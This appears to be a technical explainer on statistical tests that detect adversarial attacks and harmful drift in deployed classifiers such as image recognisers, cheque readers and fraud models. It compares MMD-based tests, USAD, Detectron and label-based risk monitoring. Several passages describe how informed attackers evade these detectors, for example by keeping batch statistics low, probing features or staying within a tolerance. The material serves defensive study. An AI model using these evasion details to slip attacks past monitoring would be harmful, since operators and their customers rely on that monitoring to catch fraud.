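MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) − 2 × Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (nm),

where k is the similarity measure, or kernel, and the first two sums leave out the pairing of an input with itself. A common choice for k is the exponential formula given earlier, called the Gaussian kernel.

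The kernel places each input in a high-dimensional space, and MMD is the distance between the average positions of the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, these averages are equal only if the two distributions are identical, so MMD can detect any difference, given enough data. But in a small batch, chance also moves the averages, so a change that barely moves them is hard to detect.

The threshold for a suspicious MMD depends on the data, so the software compares the observed MMD with those from random divisions, or shuffles, of the pooled inputs. If b of R shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + b) / (R + 1). The software raises an alarm if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

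With 100 shuffles, the alarm goes off if b is 4 or less. If nothing has changed, the real division is just one more random division, so it has at most 5 chances in 101 of ranking among the five largest results. This keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% for any batch size, and for any other statistic used in place of MMD. The guarantee requires normal inputs in the batch to be interchangeable with those in the reference set. Consecutive video frames, or many photographs from one customer, would break this condition because they resemble one another for reasons unrelated to an attack.

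### Why the early tests missed attacks

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues proposed using this test to detect attacks. They argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would classify them correctly. This isn't quite a proof, since classifiers also make mistakes on normal data. It also doesn't establish how many inputs the test needs.

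Grosse and colleagues ran the test on MNIST digits, Android malware, and blood-serum samples from people with and without breast cancer. They measured how many attacked inputs were needed for all 200 repetitions of the test to raise an alarm. Fifty were usually enough, and the easiest attack to detect needed only ten. On MNIST, an attack that altered about 20 pixels per image needed 100, and one that altered about one pixel went undetected even with 500. Such a small change hardly affects MMD on pixels. The one-pixel images had an MMD of 0.100 from the training images, compared with 0.105 for ordinary test images.

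Carlini and Wagner soon found that the test missed attacks not designed to evade it, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Gao, Liu and colleagues reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) and traced it to the kernel, neglected test power and dependence between inputs.

A Gaussian kernel on pixels gives every part of the image equal weight, so an attack's small changes disappear among the ordinary differences between photographs. Gao and colleagues therefore measured similarity mainly using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. In their plots of these features, attacked images lacked the clear grouping by class that normal images had.

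The kernel also has a width setting, which determines how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. Earlier researchers had not chosen it to increase test power. Gao and colleagues chose the settings that maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, a ratio of signal to noise. They tuned the kernel on one part of the data and tested on the rest. This stops the tuning from causing false alarms, but it leaves fewer inputs for the test.

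Inputs can be dependent if, for example, an attacker makes several altered images from one photograph. Shuffling splits these related images between the two groups, so the shuffled results are too small and the test raises too many alarms. Gao and colleagues replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which preserves some of the dependence by multiplying the data by random weights that change gradually from one input to the next. For a live monitor, this correction matters mostly when normal inputs are related, because if only the attacked images are related, the extra alarms are correct.

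On batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the resulting test, SAMMD, had higher power against all six attacks than the other tests Gao and colleagues compared. They also tried MMD on two measures that single-input detectors use, local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis distance. Both versions raised far too many false alarms on unaltered images, which they attribute to the measures' sensitivity to any disturbance. So a measure that works for single inputs may not work in a batch test. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) later used an optimised MMD to train a network that cleans attacked images.

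### Spread and instability

SAMMD works best with large batches. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues published USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection), which they designed for small batches. They noticed that the features varied clearly more in batches of attacked images than in normal batches, while the MMD values of the two kinds of batch largely overlapped. MMD mainly reflects a set's average, so they built two statistics that measure variation instead.

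The spread statistic, which they call variance discrepancy, compares how widely the features vary within each set. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the statistic is

VD = (V_ref − V_batch)².

If two reference images have an average similarity of 0.6 and two batch images have an average similarity of 0.3, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7, and VD is 0.09. VD does not depend on where the two sets lie. It would be zero in the earlier MMD example, where the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between them, even though MMD² is 0.2.

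VD discards a lot of information, but this helps in small batches because the software estimates only one number for each set. Zhou and colleagues compared VD with an older statistic that also accounts for the directions in which the features vary. With 50 images altered by the fast gradient sign method, VD had a power of 0.957 and the older statistic had a power of 0.522.

The instability statistic, or perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how much an input's features move when the software adds a little random noise:

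1. The software makes 200 noisy copies of each input. The noise has a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range, far too little to see.
2. The classifier computes the features of every copy.
3. The software calculates the covariance matrix of each input's features across its copies.
4. It computes MMD between the reference set's matrices and the batch's matrices.

Like the dropout score, PCD relies on attacked images often lying close to a decision boundary. However, it disturbs the input instead of the network, and it doesn't reduce each input's result to one number.

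Zhou and colleagues used a simple classifier with two input values to check that the two statistics measure different things. When they increased the batch's spread without moving it closer to the boundary, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the batch closer to the boundary without changing its spread, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD stayed at about 0.003.

USAD combines the two as

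T = vᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where v is the pair (VD, PCD) and C is the covariance matrix of the two statistics when both samples are normal. The formula has the same form as the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Its effect is to count overlapping evidence only partly. Suppose each statistic equals three of its own standard deviations. If the two are unrelated, T is 3² + 3² = 18. If they have a correlation of 0.8, T is only 10, because the second statistic mostly repeats the first.

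The method then uses a permutation test on T to determine whether to raise an alarm. It needs no adversarial examples or training, but it needs the classifier's hidden features, so a customer renting the model couldn't use it.

### Batches in which every input is attacked

The table shows test power on batches made up entirely of adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack, projected gradient descent, changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. MMD-DUAL, the strongest of the older tests here, combines several kernels.

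| Test | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.832 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| Instability alone | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| Spread alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SAMMD's low power with 10 inputs may be due partly to the need to set data aside for tuning. USAD's power in this experiment came entirely from the spread statistic, so the table doesn't show a benefit from adding the instability statistic. Results on another network, WideResNet-28, do show one. With the same attack and 50 inputs, power was 0.321 for spread alone, 0.937 for instability alone, and 0.959 for USAD. Operators have reason to use both statistics because they can't know in advance which one a future attack will affect more.

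Adding more statistics to a test can reduce its power. When Zhou and colleagues included MMD as a third component, power against the weakest attacks, with changes of 1/255, fell from 0.769 to 0.611. MMD added noise but little signal for these attacks.

Very small changes were generally hard to detect. At 1/255, USAD's power with 50 inputs ranged from 0.219 to 0.810 across five attacks on ResNet-18, although every image in the batch had fooled the classifier. Among the four attacks for which Zhou and colleagues report the change in spread, the spread statistic had the lowest power against AutoAttack, which changed the spread least, and the highest against the fast gradient sign method, which changed it most. By 5/255, USAD detected every batch. The figures for weak attacks also depend on the set-up. At 2/255, power against projected gradient descent was 0.925 in the main experiment but about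 0.78 in two later experiments with a reference set of 100 images.

USAD detected every batch of images that attackers had made using other networks, including a transformer, while SAMMD often detected fewer than 40% of them. USAD also detected nearly all batches in which the attack had changed only a few pixels, the kind of change that MMD on raw pixels had missed in 2017.

On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and batches of 50, USAD's power ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 at an attack strength of 4/255, compared with 0.402 to 0.953 for SAMMD. At 1/255, USAD's power ranged from 0.135 to 0.748. With a vision transformer instead of ResNet-50, USAD detected every batch at every strength, so the choice of classifier can matter more than the size of the change. For each attack, the 1,000 repetitions behind each ImageNet figure drew their batches from the same 500 photographs, so the results may be less certain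 than they would be with 1,000 independent batches.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 65 attacked videos of people applying eye make-up or practising archery. They compared 40 attacked frames with 40 clean ones and detected 81.5% of the attacks, with no false alarms. The clean frames probably came from the same video as the frames under test, because comparing clips from different videos, which show different people and places, should have caused false alarms. An operator wouldn't have a clean copy of an attacked video, so the result may not carry over to live use.

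### Would a single-input score have done as well?

Zhou and colleagues compared USAD mainly with MMD tests. They left detectors that check one input at a time out of the main comparison because those detectors don't guarantee a false-alarm rate. A KS test on the detectors' scores does control that rate, but nobody seems to have compared it with USAD. Published figures allow a rough estimate of how the two would compare.

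The autoencoder score caught at most about 80% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at a threshold that 5% of normal images exceeded. If it caught 80%, a batch of ten attacked images would produce an expected gap of 0.75 between the cumulative distributions. With 100 reference images, the KS test raises an alarm at a gap of about 0.45, so it would nearly always detect such a batch. Detecting a batch of ten attacked images is a great improvement on SAMMD, but a decent score could probably do it too.

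For the smallest changes on ImageNet, a score might do better than USAD. EPS-AD, the detector based on a diffusion model, had an AUC of at least 0.955 for changes of 1/255. An AUC that high guarantees that the two cumulative score distributions differ by at least 0.70 at some point. With 50 images in each sample, the KS test requires a difference of only 0.27, so it would almost never miss the attack, whereas USAD's power was between 0.135 and 0.748. However, the two papers may not have used identical attack settings, and EPS-AD is slow and requires adversarial examples for training. Still, the evidence for whole-batch tests like USAD shows that they catch more attacks than older whole-batch tests, not that they catch more than batch tests on good scores.

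### When attacks are rare

A real attacker will seldom supply a whole batch. In batches of 50 with changes of 4/255, USAD's power fell from 0.900 when 60% of the images were clean to 0.350 when 80% were. The spread statistic alone had a power of 0.778 at 80% clean, while none of the MMD tests exceeded 0.1. The instability statistic had a power of 0.066 in these batches, barely above the false-alarm rate, so including it mostly added noise.

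Zhou and colleagues then tested smaller shares with a stronger attack, 8/255, and a reference set of 100 images. The table gives USAD's power.

| Attacked share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

When 2% of the images in a batch were attacked, USAD was hardly better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time, even with 20 attacked images in the batch. The MMD tests did much worse at 10%, where the best reached 0.578 with a batch of 1,000.

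The batch of 1,000 helped so little at low shares because the reference set stayed small. What matters is the effective sample size,

N = nm / (n + m),

for n reference inputs and m batch inputs. Reliable detection requires N × f² × Δ² to exceed a certain value, where f is the attacked share and Δ measures how much attacked and normal inputs differ in the statistic. Halving f therefore requires an N four times as large. With 100 reference images, going from a batch of 50 to one of 1,000 raises N only from 33 to 91, and no batch can raise it above 100. With 1,000 images in each set, N would be 500. An operator who worries about rare attacks should thus enlarge the reference set as well as the batch, which is cheap because normal inputs are plentiful.

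The same rule applies to the KS test on scores, which would do worse than USAD with so few reference images. With 100 reference images and a batch of 1,000, the test needs a gap of about 0.142 to detect an attack. If 10% of the batch is attacked, even a perfect score produces an expected gap of only 0.10, so the test would miss the attack more often than not. USAD detected it 96% of the time. A larger reference set would also help the KS test, reducing the gap it needs to 0.061 with 1,000 images in each set.

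### Batches from informed attackers

An attacker who knows about the test has to keep the whole batch's statistic low, as well as each input's score. Gao and colleagues report that when attackers tried to fool the classifier and keep the statistic low together, the share of their images that fooled the classifier fell from 100% to 61%, and SAMMD still detected the batches. However, the attackers had prepared for a version of the test with fixed settings, because SAMMD retunes its kernel on the data it receives.

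Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with changes of 4/255. In each row of the table, the informed attacker targeted that row's statistic.

| Test | Uninformed, 10 inputs | Informed, 10 inputs | Informed, 20 inputs | Informed, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread alone | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| Instability alone | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

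The combination clearly helps here. The spread statistic, which was the best single choice against uninformed attackers, lost most of its power once attackers targeted it. The instability statistic lost much less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that attackers can bring the spread back to normal fairly easily, but can't easily make an image stable and still fool the classifier. The operator has to choose between the combination and the spread statistic alone, which is better at finding rare attacks by people who don't know about it.

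USAD's power of 1.000 with 50 inputs against one informed attack did not carry over to another. The paper's standard setting for iterative attacks allows only five steps. In a separate experiment, informed attackers used a Carlini-Wagner attack with 200 steps, and USAD detected 44.8% of batches of 50. This is well above the 5% false-alarm rate, but more than half of the batches went undetected.

PFD, a recent detector that tests inputs one at a time, caught none of the images when the same kind of attack targeted it. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that USAD is much more robust. But the comparison favours USAD because it used 50 images for each decision and PFD used one. A two-sided KS test on 50 PFD scores might have detected the attack, particularly if the attackers had pushed the scores below their normal range.

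In both experiments, every image in the batch was adversarial. USAD loses the most power when the attacker is informed and when only a few altered inputs are mixed with normal ones. Zhou and colleagues give no figures for the two conditions combined.

### What the operator gains and loses

Testing a batch as a whole combines weak evidence from many inputs, as a KS test on scores does. The permutation test also controls the false-alarm rate without assumptions about the shape of the data or the kind of attack. With either test, that rate applies to each batch, so dividing the same inputs into smaller batches produces more false alarms. A service with 10,000 inputs a day would fill 200 batches of 50, and at a threshold of 0.05 about ten would raise a false alarm. Reducing this to one a day would take a threshold of 0.005, which requires at least 199 shuffles.

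The operator also has to wait for the batch to fill. At 10,000 inputs a day, 50 inputs take about seven minutes and 1,000 take nearly two and a half hours. If the system returns its answers immediately, the first attacks will have succeeded before the alarm goes off, so the alarm is more useful against a sustained campaign than against a single forged cheque. Overlapping batches can shorten the wait but require more tests.

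As with the KS test, the alarm doesn't identify the attacked inputs, and a harmless change in spread or instability can also trigger it. Zhou and colleagues suggest following an alarm with a detector that checks inputs one at a time. They also show how to divide VD and PCD into a contribution from each input. For instance, if the batch is more varied than the reference set, the images that least resemble the others contribute most to VD, and an operator could inspect those first. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover this ranking, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often the top-ranked images had been attacked. An adversarial score also gives each input a number, but researchers have tested such scores on single inputs.

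## Can the test tell an attack from an accident?

An operator who has traced an alarm to a group of high-scoring inputs still has to find out what changed them. The operator may need to block the sender if someone altered the images on purpose, or have the scanner cleaned if its lens is dirty. The adversarial score can't identify the cause by itself, because it depends only on the image and the model. If a smudge happened to change an image's pixels in the same way as an attack, the image would get the same score.

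### Four combinations of harm and intent

Harm and intent can combine in four ways. The table uses the example of a bank that reads cheques.

| Case | Example | Does the autoencoder score rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and deliberate | A fraudster alters digits and the classifier misreads them | Usually, unless the attack also fools the classifier on the reconstruction |
| Harmful and accidental | A dirty lens blurs digits and the classifier misreads them | Often, if the autoencoder undoes some of the blur |
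| Harmless and deliberate | A fraudster alters digits but the classifier still reads them correctly | Sometimes, if the attack nearly succeeded or disturbed the reconstruction |
| Harmless and accidental | Customers write more sevens than before | Usually not, if sevens score about the same as other digits |

A failed attack can raise the score because the score increases with any gap between the two predictions, even one too small to change the classifier's answer. In the earlier two-class example, a normal input had the prediction (0.90, 0.10), its reconstruction had (0.88, 0.12), and the score was 0.002. Suppose an attack shifts the input's prediction to (0.70, 0.30) but leaves the reconstruction's prediction unchanged. The classifier still gives the right answer, but the score is 0.11, more than 50 times the normal one. A batch with enough failed attacks like this would raise an alarm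 with no loss of accuracy.

Vacanti and Van Looveren's informed attackers also raised the scores while doing little harm to the classifier. An alarm about failed attacks is still useful, since the attacker may try again, but it isn't a sign that the classifier is giving wrong answers.

### What an alarm establishes

Seldon's documentation for Alibi Detect says that an adversarial drift detector "flags malicious data drift". The data behind this claim contain natural corruptions and a change in class proportions, but no attacks. Seldon uses "malicious" to mean harmful, and the data are relevant to harm, but they are not evidence that the detector recognises bad intentions.

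The detector did not flag the changed class proportions because the scores hardly changed. According to the documentation, the reason was that the new proportions did not affect the classifier's performance, but the detector has no information about performance. Scores and performance often change together, but not always, as the near misses show.

An alarm therefore shows, subject to the false-alarm rate, that the gap between the two predictions is distributed differently than in the reference set. It is reasonable to suspect that the change is harmful, because misclassified inputs tend to have high scores. There is much less reason to infer that someone caused it deliberately, since accidents are probably more common than attacks.

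Suppose that out of 1,000 batches, 2 contain an attack, 20 contain accidental damage and the rest are normal. If the test detects 90% of both kinds of change and has a 5% false-alarm rate, it will raise about 69 alarms. About 2 will come from attacks, 18 from accidents and 49 from chance. A stricter threshold combined with larger batches could remove most of the chance alarms, but accidents would still cause ten times as many alarms as attacks, the same ratio as in the batches themselves. An alarm is evidence of an attack rather than an accident only if the test detects a larger share of attacks than of accidents.

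### USAD and a natural shift

Zhou and colleagues compared the two detection rates for one natural change, CIFAR-10.1. This is a set of new photographs collected to match the original CIFAR-10 data as closely as possible (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*). The attack was projected gradient descent with changes of up to 4/255. Zhou and colleagues drew 30 reference sets of 100 images and tested 100 batches of 50 images against each set, separately for USAD's two statistics.

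| Statistic | CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged | Attacked batches flagged | Attacked batches flagged when only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Instability | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |

Zhou and colleagues count the flagged CIFAR-10.1 batches as false alarms. At their usual threshold of 0.05, chance would flag about 5% of batches, so the new photographs added only three to five percentage points to the false-alarm rate. When they raised the threshold until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded it, almost every attacked batch still did.

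With the higher threshold, an alarm is about 100 times as likely for an attacked batch as for a CIFAR-10.1 batch, so an alarm is evidence of an attack rather than an accident of that kind. If every accident in the invented example resembled CIFAR-10.1, an alarm would change the odds from ten to one in favour of an accident to about ten to one in favour of an attack.

However, few accidental shifts are that mild. Zhou and colleagues tested only this one natural shift, and fog or a new camera might change the spread of the features as much as an attack does.

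The attacked batches also seem to have consisted entirely of adversarial examples. In the earlier experiment where 80% of each batch was clean, the instability statistic detected only 6.6% of attacked batches, less than the 7.77% of CIFAR-10.1 batches it flagged here. An alarm from this statistic would therefore not help distinguish such a diluted attack from an accident. An alarm from the spread statistic, which detected 77.8% of the same diluted batches, would still be evidence of an attack.

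There is also some doubt about whether CIFAR-10.1 is harmless. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new photographs fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, put the range at 3% to 15%. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), uses CIFAR-10.1 as an example of a harmful change, so flagging a batch of it is a success in their tests but an error in those of Zhou and colleagues. An operator who tolerates a ten-point drop would probably agree with Zhou and colleagues, and one who tolerates only three points would not. CIFAR-10.1 is therefore a better test of whether USAD can separate attacks from natural changes than of whether it ignores harmless ones.

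### Close enough instead of identical

Part of the problem is that an ordinary two-sample test checks only whether the reference inputs and the recent ones have the same distribution. In a live service the two distributions are seldom exactly equal, and a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial difference. For example, suppose the true gap between two cumulative score distributions is 0.03. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the KS test raises an alarm only if the observed gap reaches 0.061, so it will usually raise none. With 5,000 in each, the threshold falls to 0.027 and the test will raise an alarm more often than not, although the change is no more serious.

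Zhou and colleagues suggest closeness testing as a remedy. A closeness test asks whether

d(P, Q) ≤ ε,

where d is a distance between distributions and ε is the largest difference that the operator is willing to accept. If ε were 0.05 in the KS example, larger samples would make an alarm less likely, because they would show more clearly that the gap is only 0.03.

*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025), which shares four authors with the USAD paper, develops a test of this kind from NAMMD, a version of MMD that accounts for the spread of the data. This makes NAMMD values easier to compare across pairs of datasets. The paper suggests using the test to decide when a model needs retraining.

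USAD's permutation test can't supply a threshold that allows for acceptable change, because shuffling only shows what happens when the distributions are identical. Zhou and colleagues propose setting the threshold from examples of acceptable change, as they did with CIFAR-10.1, and leave a formal procedure with guarantees to future work. The operator would need examples of the harmless changes that will occur later, such as next winter's lighting or next year's phones. A threshold based on one mild shift may be too low for those.

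A tolerance limits only how much the data may change, so an attacker could also do damage while staying within it. If 80% of attacked inputs and 5% of normal ones exceed some score, the gap at that score reaches a tolerance of 0.05 only when 6.7% of inputs are attacked. At 10,000 inputs a day, someone could send more than 600 altered inputs every day without exceeding the tolerance.

### Looking for harm with few or no labels

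An operator who mainly wants to know whether the model is failing can set intent aside and look for harm. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues propose a heuristic that needs a small number of labels:

1. Train a new classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs.
2. Select the recent inputs that it most confidently identifies as recent.
3. Ask a person to label them.
4. Compare the deployed model's accuracy on these inputs with its normal accuracy. A large drop indicates a harmful change.

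The heuristic separated harmful from harmless changes in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments. For instance, it judged the difference between MNIST's official training and test images harmless. They report that labeling 0.1% to 1% of the inputs, or 10 to 100 out of 10,000, was enough to approximate accuracy well.

The heuristic can exaggerate the harm because it measures accuracy on the most unusual inputs. If 50 of 10,000 inputs are unusual and the model gets half of them wrong, the heuristic gives an accuracy of 50%, but those errors lower overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. The heuristic may also miss subtle attacks if the new classifier can't distinguish them from normal inputs. The operator could instead select the inputs with the highest adversarial scores, and the person labelling them might also notice a mask or a cropped logo.

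Ginsberg and colleagues' method, the Detectron, needs no labels for recent inputs. It trains new classifiers to fit the original labelled data but disagree with the deployed model on the recent batch. A new classifier can hardly do both if the batch resembles the training data, because disagreeing would also make it misclassify familiar inputs. Disagreeing is easy when the batch is unlike the training data, which suggests that the training data don't determine the right answers for those inputs.

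Apart from a constant factor, each new classifier g minimises

Σ ℓ(g(x), y) + λ × Σ ℓ′(g(x̃), f(x̃)).

The left sum runs over training inputs x with labels y and penalises wrong answers. The right sum runs over recent inputs x̃ and penalises agreement with the deployed model f. For a batch of m inputs, λ is 1/(m + 1). If a correct answer on a training input earns one point, disagreeing on all 50 inputs of a batch earns 50/51 of a point, so the training data take priority.

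The software trains up to five classifiers, each on the recent inputs where all the previous ones agreed with the deployed model. It then calculates the share of the recent batch on which at least one classifier disagreed with the model. It repeats this procedure on 100 samples of normal inputs and raises an alarm if the recent batch shows more disagreement than 95% of them. A variant uses a KS test on the entropy of the classifiers' average predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

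Nguyen and colleagues, from the same Toronto group, published a successor called D3M in 2025. Developers give the model a last layer that represents a range of plausible settings, so the software can draw many slightly different versions of each prediction without training new classifiers for every batch. It raises an alarm when the set of draws that differs most from the model's average predictions does so unusually often. Once the model is in use, D3M needs neither labels nor the training data, which matters to a hospital that can't keep patient records on every device.

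The table shows how often the methods detected changes that had lowered accuracy, with 50 inputs per batch. The medical data come from several hospitals and consist of tissue slides (Camelyon17) and patient records (the heart-disease data).

| Data | KS tests on class probabilities | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12% | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 87% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
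| Heart disease | 46% | 82% | 100% | 69% |

The comparison probably makes D3M look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, but their figures for the older methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart-disease data.

Since every change in the table was harmful, the figures don't show whether the methods ignore harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts deaths in hospital, trained on records from before 2018. Its performance hardly fell on later records, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and every method detected the change. The results are encouraging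 for accidental drift, but the experiments involved natural changes, so they don't show how either method responds to an attack.

### Tracking errors with labels

If true labels arrive at least for some inputs, the operator can measure harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two cautious estimates of the model's error rate. U₀ is an upper bound on the original error rate, calculated from labelled data before release. L_t is a lower bound on the average error rate since release, which the software updates as labels arrive. With a tolerance of ε, the alarm goes off when

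L_t > U₀ + ε.

Suppose the model had a 7% error rate before release, the allowance for uncertainty is 2.5 percentage points and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm goes off once the operator can be confident that the live error rate exceeds 14.5%. The bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check after every label and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. Repeated batch tests at a fixed threshold do not guarantee this.

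Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on corrupted MNIST digits with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digit within the image consistently caused an alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the corruptions they tried. On CIFAR-10 photographs with three levels of fog, they tracked a model that returns a set of possible classes and allowed a five-point rise in how often the set left out the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently exceeded this tolerance. Both results show why it is better to measure harm than to judge it by how the images look.

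The main obstacle is the supply of labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the need for them with a second model that guesses the missing ones. Because the guesses may be wrong, the method corrects them on the inputs whose true labels are known. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

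E_unlabelled + (E_true − E_guessed).

E_unlabelled is the error rate on unlabelled inputs according to the guesses. The other two terms are the error rates on the labelled inputs, first according to the true labels and then according to the guesses. If these three rates are 12%, 15% and 10%, the estimate is 17%. Because of the correction, the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the guesses, though better guesses lead to faster alarms.

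In one experiment, noise in CIFAR-10 photographs gradually increased, and the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for tracking with the true labels alone. A 2025 method by Schirmer and colleagues that uses no labels never raised an alarm. The guesses therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth, which is useful, but the delay was still long. The allowed chance of a false alarm was also fairly high, at up to 25% over the whole run.

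### Harm that leaves the scores unchanged

Risk tracking can also detect concept drift that changes the correct answers but not the distribution of inputs. An adversarial score cannot detect this drift because it is calculated without the correct answers.

Even a serious attack can leave a model's scores unchanged. Suppose a bank's fraud model is right about 950 of 1,000 payments. Criminals then take over some shops that used to be honest, and 100 payments that the model correctly approved last month would be fraudulent this month. The amounts, times and shop names are the same, so the model gives each payment the same score as before. The KS statistic doesn't change, but accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

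Larger batches or a better score wouldn't help, since there is no difference in the inputs to find. The same limit applies to the Detectron and D3M. Ginsberg and colleagues say that covariate shift is the only type of shift identifiable without labels. The heuristic from *Failing Loudly* uses labels, but only on inputs that look unusual, and here none do. Labels on a random sample of payments would reveal the problem if they reflect the new facts. In Zhang, Cai and colleagues' method, the guessed labels might be out of date, but the true labels would correct for this.

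### Evidence from outside the scores

To establish intent, an operator needs information that the scores don't contain, starting with who sent each input. In the earlier example, 48 of the 200 inputs in a batch scored above the threshold. Suppose one account sent 40 of the 200. If the high scores were spread evenly among senders, about 10 of that account's inputs would score above the threshold. If 38 do, chance is not a believable explanation. But a customer with a broken phone camera could produce the same pattern, so the operator would want to know whether the account's images are also blurred in places that don't affect the answer.

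Repeated, nearly identical inputs are harder to explain as an accident. An attacker without a copy of the model usually has to query it many times, so the server logs might show hundreds of nearly identical images from one sender, followed by one that the model misclassifies. An attacker can spread these queries over many accounts, so the search for near-duplicates should cover all senders. An attacker who prepares the attack on a substitute model may not leave these repeated queries in the logs.

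The bank can also check the direction of the errors. A dirty lens should cause the classifier to misread some amounts as too high and others as too low. If nearly all the errors favour the person who paid in the cheque, fraud is more likely. The bank can also compare the image with the paper cheque. If the image contains fine changes that appear neither on the paper nor in a new scan of it, something altered the file after scanning.

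Zhou and colleagues suggest that after an alarm, the system could limit traffic from the source, run defences that need more computation, or send the inputs to a person for inspection. A bank can take any of these steps before it knows the cause, and inspecting the cheques by hand would limit losses from either a fraudster or a dirty lens. The bank should wait for evidence from the logs and the cheques before it closes an account or accuses the owner.

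## How is deliberate drift detected when attackers keep changing tactics?

A fraudster whose altered cheques stop working will probably try something else. For years, spammers, card thieves, network intruders and writers of malware (harmful software) find out what the deployed model lets through, send more of it, and start again when the operator updates the model. The experiments described so far mostly test one attack against one fixed classifier. In a longer contest, the operator also has to retrain the model, and each retraining gives attackers a new model to study and a chance to influence what it learns.

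### Drift that depends on the model

Sethi and Kantardzic define adversarial drift as a change that affects only the malicious class and that attackers intend to make the deployed model fail. The drift also depends on that model, which the defender can exploit. If attackers adapt to whatever classifier they face, its designer partly determines which attacks they will use.

Sethi and Kantardzic credit this view to earlier work, particularly that of Kantchelian and colleagues in 2013, who also described the worst outcome for a defender, a "data nullification" attack. In this attack, attackers learn enough about the training data to imitate legitimate inputs perfectly. Retraining on the same features is then useless because the two classes look alike, so people have to examine the attacks by hand to find new features.

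Attackers can learn which features to imitate by probing a classifier. Suppose that legitimate inputs have the features (1, 1) and malicious ones have (0, 0). If the classifier checks both features, attackers who probe it learn that both matter and send (1, 1), which is identical to a legitimate input. If it checks only the first feature, attackers learn to set that one to 1. The classifier accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so probing can't reveal whether the second feature matters. An attacker who leaves it at 0 gets past the classifier, but the input still differs from legitimate ones.

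This contradicts the usual advice to include as many informative features as possible in a security model. The simpler classifier is easier to fool, but the operator has a better chance of noticing an attack and recovering from it.

### One model answers, another watches

Sethi and Kantardzic turned this idea into a system called Predict-Detect:

1. The software ranks the features by how well each one separates the two classes, then deals them out alternately into two groups, so that both groups contain useful features.
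2. It trains a prediction model on one group and a hidden detection model on the other. Each model receives the whole input, but training has taught it to ignore the other model's features.
3. The prediction model answers every query. The detection model also classifies each input, but nobody outside sees its answers.
4. The software keeps a running average of how often the two models disagree.
5. If the average moves too far from its normal level, people label the next group of inputs. If accuracy on these has fallen significantly, both models retrain on them.

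The running average after input t is

PD_t = λ × PD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) × Dis_t,

where Dis_t is 1 if the models disagree on that input and 0 if they agree. For a group size of N, λ is (N − 1)/N. The alarm goes off when PD_t differs from its normal value by more than three standard deviations, both estimated from the training data.

Disagreement acts as an adversarial score of either 0 or 1, and the running average replaces the batch. The method resembles the distillation score for images, which compares a classifier with a smaller copy. But here the two models share no features, so an attack fitted to one is less likely to work on the other.

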